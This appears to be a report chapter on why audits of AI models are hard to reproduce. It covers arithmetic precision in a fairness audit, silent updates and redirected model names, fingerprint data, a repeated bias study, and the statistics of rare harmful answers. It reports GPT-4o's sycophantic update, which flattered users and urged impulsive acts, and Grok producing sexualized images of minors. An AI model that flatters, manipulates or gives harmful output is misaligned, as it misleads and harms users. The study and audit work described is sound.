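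Some newer models no longer let users control the temperature. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach noted in a 2026 blog post that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore both temperature and top-p. Future Gemini models will reject requests that include these settings, according to Google's migration guide, as quoted by EvoLink, a company that sells access to models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 have also dropped them, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that requests to Sonnet 5 that include the settings will still succeed, but the settings will have no effect.

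This can make an audit report wrong without anyone noticing. An auditor's old script may request temperature 0 from one of these models and get a normal answer, so the auditor will report a temperature that the service never used. A developer that tried to reproduce the test internally at an actual temperature of 0 would be running a different test.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can avoid these limits. They can set the temperature and seed, use deterministic software, and choose the numerical precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each number. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites earlier research in which 32-bit arithmetic reduced the fluctuations compared with the more common 16-bit formats, but used more memory and computing time.

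### A fairness audit under different arithmetic

Differences in arithmetic can change the wording of a model's answers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) examined whether they can also change decisions about people, and therefore the result of a fairness audit. They kept the model, the records, the decision threshold and the audit code fixed, and changed only how the computer ran the model.

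The records came from public US data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. The study tested three kinds of conventional statistical model and two open-weight language models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the larger Mistral Small 3.2. For the language models, the researchers wrote out each record as text and added a question with two possible answer words. The model scored both words, and a record counted as selected if the difference between the scores reached a fixed threshold. This involved no random draw, so temperature and seeds could not affect the outcome.

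With strict 32-bit arithmetic, all 204,204 of the smaller language model's decisions matched those of a more precise 64-bit reference on all three GPUs tested, two from NVIDIA and one from AMD. NVIDIA's faster TF32 mode rounds numbers before multiplying them, which slightly changed the results and altered 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on the other. All of these were close to the threshold. The overlap between the two sets implies that only about 22 decisions changed on both GPUs, so who was affected depended partly on the GPU.

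These changes were too few to alter any of the audit's verdicts in the tests the researchers had planned in advance. In a later analysis that weighted the census records to represent the population, one verdict changed because a gap of 0.04999 rose to just over the limit of 0.05.

Many companies serve models in 8-bit formats, which are faster and need less memory. When Zhang and Chu ran the smaller model in 8-bit format with vLLM, a widely used serving program, 3,654 decisions changed, or 1.8%. This setup had a larger effect on one of the audits of the larger model, in which it classified 20,000 people as employed or not. The researchers measured the gap between men and women in two ways. The first was the difference between the shares of men and women that the model classified as employed. The second calculated that difference separately for people who had jobs and people who did not, and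 took the larger of the two. A gap of more than 5 percentage points counted as a failure.

| Configuration | People selected | Gap in selection, men and women | Larger gap after separating people with and without jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit (reference) | 45% | 5.67 points, fails | 5.15 points, fails |
| 16-bit, vLLM | 46% | 5.16 points, fails | 4.64 points, passes |
| 8-bit, vLLM | 54% | 4.17 points, passes | 3.94 points, passes |

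The model that failed both tests in the reference configuration passed both in the 8-bit one. The researchers warn against concluding that 8-bit arithmetic is fairer. In the reference configuration, the sampling uncertainty ranged from 4.3 to 7.0 points for the first gap and from 3.3 to 7.0 for the second. Both ranges include the 5-point limit, so a different sample of people could have changed either verdict even with the same arithmetic. The same was true of every pass or fail verdict that changed at the study's fixed thresholds.

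The 8-bit configuration also selected many more people overall. When the researchers adjusted its threshold to select as many people as the reference did, the first gap was 5.41 points and the model failed that test again. The configuration rounded the model's weights and used different serving software, so the researchers cannot attribute the change to arithmetic alone. The researchers chose the 5-point limit themselves. They also applied the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, and those verdicts were the same in every configuration.

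Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because the 8-bit configuration gave identical scores when the researchers ran it again. In a dispute, an auditor using 32-bit arithmetic and a developer using the 8-bit service could each reproduce their own scores exactly and conclude that the other had made a mistake.

A developer could also exploit the difference by looking for a configuration that passes and submitting only that one. To prevent this, Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor list the acceptable configurations before scoring any records. The auditor would then run each one at least twice and report the range of results. This works for models that the auditor can run. The auditor cannot confirm the configuration of a hosted model, and should state this in the report.

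Strict arithmetic is expensive for a busy service but may be affordable for an audit. For the smaller model, it took about 7.5 times as much computing time as a standard 16-bit configuration on the same type of GPU. At the study's rental prices, all 204,204 decisions would cost about $9 instead of a little over $1. For the larger model, strict arithmetic took 22.5 times as much computing time.

### When an audit needs identical output

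To reproduce a text bit for bit, two parties need the same weights and the same complete input, including the hidden system prompt and any documents the service added. They also need the same settings, numerical precision, software versions and chips, and the same seed if the software makes random draws. Their software must be batch-invariant, or they must run identical batches. If the test involves an agent, they have to replay its tools' recorded responses, because the live responses may have changed.

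An auditor of an open-weight model can control the conditions that make its output repeatable. For a hosted model, the developer controls most of those conditions, and OpenAI and Google don't guarantee ordinary customers identical output for identical requests. A developer's report of getting different text is therefore weak evidence against an auditor's finding. Nor can an auditor reasonably insist that the public API return the original text before the developer may dispute the finding.

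Most claims about rates can be checked without reproducing identical texts. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested how far sales phrases such as "Only a few left in stock" influence AI shopping assistants. The researchers showed models two closely matched products, added a phrase to one and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and ran 1,152 trials for each condition, 113,472 in all. With equal prices, models chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time in six of the conditions, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The researchers released their prompts, seeds and logs, so another team can check whether it gets similar price increases, even if individual trials come out differently. The later section "How many runs it takes to confirm or rebut a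 finding" covers how many trials such a check needs.

An auditor who claims only that something happened once doesn't need to get the same answer again, although an exact replay could help prove that the transcript is genuine.

Exact reproduction matters more when the dispute is about one person's result. In Zhang and Chu's mortgage data, the 8-bit configuration changed 1,789 of the smaller model's 69,370 decisions. If a lender used such a model, an applicant just below the threshold could not tell from group averages whether the lender's choice of arithmetic had caused the rejection. Someone would have to rerun that application in the lender's configuration and then in a more precise one.

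## Silent updates and the limits of version pinning

An auditor can rerun a rejected application in the lender's configuration only while that configuration exists. The developer of a hosted model can change the system at any time without changing its name. Auditors try to guard against this through version pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot rather than an alias. Pinning helps, but it keeps only part of the service constant.

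### What can change behind one name

The painkiller test from earlier sections could give a new result after a change to any of these parts.

| Part of the service | Possible change | Possible effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or conversion to a less precise number format | The model gets better or worse at the arithmetic |
| System prompt | A new instruction to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist | The model stops naming doses |
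| Filters | A new filter for questions about medicines | The service withholds some answers |
| Routing | Short questions go to a smaller model | Errors become more common |
| Retrieval | The service adds a dosing table to the question | Errors become rarer |
| Serving software | The computer adds numbers in a different order | A few answers change where two tokens had nearly equal scores |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if the developer does not link it to a named version and a date. By this definition, a change listed in a public changelog isn't silent, even if most customers never read the changelog. A new filter can be a silent update even if the weights stay the same. According to Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights on 1 July 2026, and it disclosed the change.

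### GPT-4o, deepseek-chat and gemini-3.7-flash

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In less than a week, "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. An auditor could have recorded flattery on Saturday that OpenAI could not reproduce on Wednesday, even if both reported their results correctly.

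OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected a "fairly subtle" change. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not. Its account covers only ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that the dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API changed that week.

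Outsiders have no such timetable for xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and European and US authorities intervened. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which contained the fix.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek documented its changes but kept using the same name for different models. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists 11 occasions between May 2024 and April 2026 when the alias deepseek-chat switched to a different model. Two of these switches were a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025, so an auditor who tested the alias throughout the second half of that month would have tested three models. Some changes were large. The March 2025 upgrade raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4.

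DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue deepseek-chat on 24 July 2026, but it also changed the models behind later names. On 31 July it began serving a retrained model under the name deepseek-v4-flash. On 10 September it retired that model and temporarily routed the name to its successor, V4.1 Flash.

Developers can redirect requests for a model even when its name includes a version number. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) recorded that Google made gemini-3.7-flash generally available on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until 31 December. On 8 October, Google (2026) declared the model deprecated and began sending all requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash, with no earlier warning in its changelog.

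How much this matters to an audit depends on what the auditor measured. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares the two models on seven benchmarks. On Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the newer model scored 90.8% and the older one 81.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the scores were 45.4% and 45.7%. A finding about the older model's coding ability could therefore fail to reproduce on the newer one, while a finding about its expert knowledge held up.

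Facchini found that Google disclosed this redirect in its changelog but not in the model's responses. An auditor's old script would still get normal answers. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead, according to Google. This is less convenient for customers, but an auditor could not mistake the error for a result.

Google has since redirected more model names. Requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December, after a month's notice. From 15 December, requests for gemini-4-argon, which Google released in October, will go to gemini-4-carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

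### Stable identifiers and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier stable if every request that uses it reaches the same configuration. They define stability relative to a context, such as a period, a region or a group of users. An identifier may be stable for one account on one afternoon but not across all customers over a year.

A claim about a system is bound if the system's identifier is stable throughout the context in which people mean to use the claim, and still leads to a system. Otherwise the claim is unbound. Suppose an auditor reported in September 2026 that gemini-3.7-flash recommended a dangerous dose in 3% of answers. This may have been bound as a claim about September, but it was unbound for anyone who relied on it in November, because the name then led to another model. The claim would also have become unbound if Google had let the name return an error instead,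 but readers who tried to check it would have found out immediately.

A bound claim can still be false, but others can find the right system and check it.

A dated snapshot of a hosted model stays fixed only if the developer keeps it fixed. Git, a system for tracking versions of software, solves a similar problem by identifying each saved version by a hash of its contents, so the identifier cannot move to different contents. A dated snapshot is more like a Git tag, a label such as "release 2" that programmers normally leave in place but can move to another version.

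### The system_fingerprint test

OpenAI's older chat interface returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI introduced it to identify the configuration that handled the request, and advised users to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could be used as a stable reference.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names, 11,600 for each. They sent requests in groups of 100, always with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. All requests came from one US account and one IP address, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

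| Model name requested | Share of the most common fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |

Even the dated snapshots had dozens of fingerprints or more. If *p*ᵢ is the share of fingerprint *i*, the probability that two answers drawn at random from the sample have the same fingerprint is

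Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² ≤ *p*ₘₐₓ

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the share of the most common fingerprint. For the dated version of gpt-4.1, two such answers would therefore match at most 8.4% of the time. An auditor and OpenAI could both pin that snapshot and would still usually see different fingerprints. The field is useless for confirming that they reached the same configuration, as Ristea and Mavroudis conclude.

They also conclude that dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. This is true if every new fingerprint counts as a new configuration, but under their own definition an identifier is unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. They compared fingerprints, not answers, so their data cannot show whether the differences were material. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new one might reflect a new safety filter or only a different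 group of servers.

Other evidence suggests that many of the differences were minor. According to Facchini, OpenAI's documentation describes infrastructure changes as happening a few times a year. That is hard to reconcile with 163 fingerprints in two months, unless OpenAI runs many slightly different configurations at once or the fingerprint also reflects changes that OpenAI considers too small to count.

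The fingerprints carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to at the time, according to OpenAI's documentation. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared none with any other model name. This pattern is compatible with OpenAI having kept each snapshot's weights unchanged throughout.

A change of serving software can still affect results. In the fairness audit described in the previous section, moving the smaller model to 8-bit serving changed 1.8% of its decisions. Finding out whether the gpt-4.1 fingerprints mark similar changes would require comparing the answers that came with each one. Until then, a changed fingerprint is not enough for a developer to dismiss a finding or for an auditor to prove that the developer altered the model's behaviour. The section "Checking which model gave an answer"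 covers tests for changes in the answers themselves.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich compared models' answers over time. The models played a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and whether the university was elite. Each run tested 216 combinations 25 times each, for 5,400 calls in total.

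Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls over 13 months. After a year, only one of the four original models, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name and by the same route. Hashes confirmed that the prompts for the two September runs were byte-for-byte identical.

The table gives some of the results for gpt-4.1 as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). A positive number means the group named first received more.

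| Comparison | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

In September 2025, the model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average. A year later, the difference was about €13,000, and the advantage for French names had disappeared.

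A joint test of nine such effects found a change that chance would be unlikely to produce (*p* = 0.005). The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The experiment used only 36 founder names, and a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to origin or gender. When Facchini allowed for this and for having tested nine effects, no individual change was statistically significant.

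It is also unclear how much the model varies without any update. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, five weeks later. For the elite advantage, the one-year change was about ten times the five-week change, but this ratio overstates the evidence for drift because the two autumn runs happened to agree within 0.01. Judging by the study's margins of error, sampling alone would make two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.03 on average.

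Other models changed more in five weeks than gpt-4.1 had in a year. The elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-5.6 Sol, it also rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini treats that model as unstable rather than updated, and cannot say whether Claude's change was real or noise. To distinguish real changes from noise, an auditor would need several runs at each date to compare the differences between dates with those within each date.

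The auditor's records are also incomplete. In 2025 Facchini's software did not store the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The surviving test code is the only evidence that the first run reached gpt-4.1. The results therefore support only the conclusion that requests under this name probably produced a different pattern of bias a year later. It is unclear from them whether OpenAI changed the weights, the serving software or something else.

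The direction of the bias stayed the same for much longer than its size did. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs of the standard pitch, across models from five developers. When Facchini tried six pitches on six models in October 2026, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek's V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

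An audit's broad conclusion can remain useful after its numbers have gone out of date. The finding that models of this kind favour graduates of elite universities still held after the change of models, but the finding that the model gave them €17,000 more did not. Facchini tested only one kind of decision and takes no position on whether the preference is unfair.

### How much notice customers get

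Facchini also examined the policies of the five developers and of Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. The table shows the shortest notice each promised before retiring a generally available model, as of 29 October 2026.

| Company | Promised notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialized variants | Gave 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
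| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still active and will not retire before September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable models | Gave about 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash, and redirected gemini-3.7-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice their general policies promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Facchini found the promises in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, though large customers may have negotiated better terms. One person classified the documents, with help from a language model.

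These periods are all shorter than a year. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. An employer could commission an audit in January, see the developer retire the model in July, and still hold a valid audit of a model it can no longer use. A dispute may also outlast the model if an auditor publishes in the month the developer announces a retirement, because three months may not be enough to agree on a test, run it and investigate a disagreement.

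### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Safety evaluations by developers have the same weakness as outside audits. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of 29 questions about how nine developers disclose changes they make after release. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access.

All nine developers offered model names with a version or date, but only five documented a way to pin an exact version. Two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight had a changelog, but most used it for new models and prices, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven also ran a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot it used.

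Of the nine, seven published numerical safety results, but an outsider could not trace an API answer back to an evaluation for any of them and verify that the same system had produced both. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify how these names correspond.

The score of zero out of nine reflects a strict standard. Anthropic says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, so a reader can at least match the name in the API to the report. Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic credit for naming the snapshot but not for traceability, because nobody outside the company can check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones it evaluated. Some of the report's figures on dangerous capabilities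 also come from other internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

The scorecard measures only what developers disclose, so a developer's score may not reflect how often it changes its models. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that better links are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available. An auditor can record the hash and request the same deployment later. The hash is a stronger identifier than a date in a model's name, but the auditor still depends on Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

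### Why developers do not wait or announce

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a system quickly and without advance notice. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI could change the system prompt in one night, while restoring the old model took another day. Few users would have benefited from a notice period. If a developer finds a way around a safety filter, announcing it before fixing it would help attackers.

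Capacity is another reason, because old models take up machines that could serve newer ones. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to keep enough capacity for existing and new applications. This protected existing customers, but an auditor who had never used the models could no longer use the API to check someone else's findings about them. Google said at the time that the models were not deprecated, but it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later.

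Redirecting a model name also keeps customers' software running, and DeepSeek gave compatibility as its reason for routing deepseek-v4-flash to the newer model. A company with a simple chatbot may well prefer a slightly different model to an error message. An error is better for an auditor, and a developer could satisfy both by letting customers choose.

Developers have some freedom over retirement dates. In September 2026 DeepSeek extended the life of its V4 Pro model because users asked it to. Urgency can justify changing a model before announcing it, but the developer can still publish a dated entry afterwards explaining the change. OpenAI acknowledged that its release notes had not given enough information about its changes to GPT-4o.

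### What pinning secures and what old weights would add

Pinning protects an auditor from the most obvious problem, an alias that moves to a new model between two tests. It also gives the auditor and the developer a precise name for the model they are arguing about. If the developer keeps its promise not to change the snapshot, both sides use the same weights for as long as it is available.

Even when a model is pinned, the rest of the service may still change. Facchini found that only Anthropic promised without conditions that a pinned model would stay the same, and that promise excluded infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. An auditor who pinned a Claude snapshot in the painkiller test would be protected against retraining but not against a new filter for questions about medicines. Pinning an API model also does not help an auditor test a chatbot if the developer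 does not disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

After a developer retires a snapshot, another host may still offer it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Such a copy is useful but may come with different filters. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

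A developer that keeps the weights of retired models can rerun an old test on them much later. If the old model reproduces the auditor's finding but the current model does not, the difference shows that the system has changed and does not refute the finding.

If the old weights do not reproduce the finding, the auditor may have been wrong, or the behaviour may have depended on a system prompt or filter that nobody kept. The developer therefore needs to archive system prompts, filters, default settings and serving software along with the weights. Storing them takes far fewer machines than keeping the model available to customers.

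Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, according to Facchini. To repeat a test on an old model, an auditor would still need Anthropic to load the model and run the test, or let someone else run it.

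## How many runs it takes to confirm or rebut a finding

A developer that still has the old model can repeat an auditor's test on it, but has to decide how many runs to make. If the behaviour appears in only a few answers out of a hundred, forty runs are usually too few to confirm or rebut the finding.

### The margin around the auditor's figure

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for medical advice 200 times and gets 12 harmful answers, a rate of 6%. The developer runs the test 40 times, gets no harmful answers and announces that it could not reproduce the finding. Assume for now that the runs are independent and that both sides correctly identify harmful answers.

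Another 200 runs might well give 8 harmful answers, or 17. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If many auditors calculated 95% intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, the limits of the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96, are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

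For 12 in 200, this gives 3.5% to 10.2%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to publish error bars and recommended a simpler formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It works well for large tests, but for the developer's 0 in 40 it gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though 40 runs cannot prove harm impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

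### Forty clean runs and a hundred

If the true rate of harmful answers is 6%, the chance of 40 harmless runs in a row is 0.94 to the power of 40, or about 8%. The true rate may also be lower than the auditor's estimate, which would make a run of harmless answers more likely. The table shows how often the developer would see no harmful answers at three rates within the auditor's interval.

| True rate | Chance of 0 in 40 | Chance of 0 in 100 |
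|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 24% | 2.8% |
| 6% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| 10.2% | 1.4% | 0.002% |

If the behavior occurs in 3.5% of runs, about one developer in four would not see it in 40 runs, so this developer has not rebutted the finding. A hundred clean runs would be much stronger evidence against the finding.

The rule of three leads to the same conclusion from the developer's side. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs is the rate *p* at which *n* clean runs would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is about 3/*n*. For 40 runs that is 7.5%, which is above the auditor's 6%, and for 100 runs it is 3%, which is below it.

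Fisher's exact test allows for the uncertainty in both results at once. It starts from the assumption that the two sides tested systems with the same rate, so that the 12 harmful answers fell at random among all 240 runs. The chance that all 12 would land in the auditor's 200 is

(200/240) × (199/239) × … × (189/229) ≈ 10.6%

The usual two-sided test also counts the chance of results at least as unlikely in the other direction, here four or more harmful answers among the developer's 40. This gives a *p*-value of 0.23, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the developer had found no harmful answers in 100 runs, the *p*-value would be 0.01.

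Even a low *p*-value shows only that the two tests probably had different rates, not why. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 3% (80% power), each side needs about 750 runs. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts on each side.

### Rare behaviour

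If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared this figure with the sizes of eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, would miss the harmful answer 59% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough for the same 95% chance, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

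A developer may need more than 3,000 runs to rebut a rare finding. Suppose the auditor estimates a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 3 harmful answers in 3,000 runs. The 95% interval extends down to about 1 in 2,900, and at that rate 3,000 runs would produce no harmful answers 36% of the time. The developer would need roughly 8,800 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a short test can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

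An automatic grader identified the harmful answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. Somebody should therefore read the rare flagged answers before either side relies on them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found that for some attacks, especially those that try many samples, one positive verdict from a model acting as judge is weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

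Angell and colleagues also found that importance sampling could measure rare behaviour, generally with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, drew answers from this copy, and then corrected for the alteration. If the original model was only a hundredth as likely as the copy to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as one hundredth of an answer. The average of these weights estimates the original model's rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

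*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion by breaking a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. The researchers checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples, which are too few to confirm estimates for events much rarer than 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it to check a rare finding, but an auditor with only a public API could not.

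### Repeated runs of the same prompt

The calculations so far assumed that all 200 of the auditor's runs were independent. But suppose the auditor wrote 20 prompts and ran each 10 times. If a prompt has already produced a harmful answer, it is more likely than the others to produce another. Repeat runs of a prompt therefore add less information than runs of new prompts would.

The correlation *r* measures how alike the runs of one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if all runs of a prompt give the same result. With *m* runs per prompt, the design effect is

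1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective number of independent runs. With 10 runs per prompt and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the auditor's 200 runs carry the information of about 36. A correlation this high would arise if, for example, all 12 harmful answers came from two prompts, six from each. The interval around 6% widens from 3.5–10.2% to roughly 2–19%. (Kaur warns that putting the effective number into an ordinary interval formula is only an approximation.)

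Such corrections can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people, ran each prompt 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258 between runs of the same prompt, so its 2,400 runs gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, up to three times as large.

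Extra runs of the same 20 prompts would help the auditor very little. At *r* = 0.5, the effective number of runs can never exceed 20/0.5, or 40, while 200 different prompts run once each would count as 200 if the prompts were independent. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) found the same pattern in AI ratings of language learners' writing. Five runs of one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one run of each of four wordings raised it to 0.84.

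The design effect matters when the auditor wants to generalize to other prompts of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate precisely. If the developer reruns the auditor's 20 prompts, both sides can compare results prompt by prompt, and the differences between prompts cancel out.

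The developer's choice of prompts can then matter more than its number of runs. Suppose two of the 20 prompts produce a harmful answer 60% of the time and the other 18 never do. The overall rate is 6%. The developer could spend its 40 runs in several ways:

- If it runs all 20 prompts twice, only four runs use the two bad prompts. The chance of a clean result is 0.4 to the power of 4, or 2.6%.
- If it picks four prompts at random and runs each 10 times, it has a 63% chance of missing both bad prompts and seeing nothing.
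- If it runs each of the two bad prompts 20 times, a clean result is practically impossible unless something has changed.

Rewording a prompt can also hide a failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, each in four closely related versions that were run six times per model. In one spatial reasoning task, 15 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. A developer that checked such a finding with its own wording could easily conclude that the auditor had made it up. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

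Trials need to be counted differently when human testers adapt their questions as they go. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. An independent repetition would start from the beginning with another tester.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make these corrections. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, but not how often a user would have received one.

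### No significant difference and proven agreement

Suppose the developer repeats the whole test and finds 7 harmful answers in 200 runs, or 3.5%. The difference from the auditor's rate is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 6.7 if the runs are independent. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The auditor still cannot conclude that the developer has reproduced the finding, because the data would also fit a true difference of 6 points.

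To show that two results agree, the parties need a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. An equivalence test then checks whether the true difference is convincingly smaller than that margin. In its usual form, the test passes only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Here that interval runs from −1.0 to 6.0 points, so the test fails with a margin of 3 points. The two sides have shown neither a difference nor agreement, and they need more runs.

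If both true rates equal *p* and the margin is *m*, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

independent runs on each side. For a rate of 6% and a margin of 3 points, this is about 1,070 runs. Reducing the margin to 2 points raises it to about 2,400.

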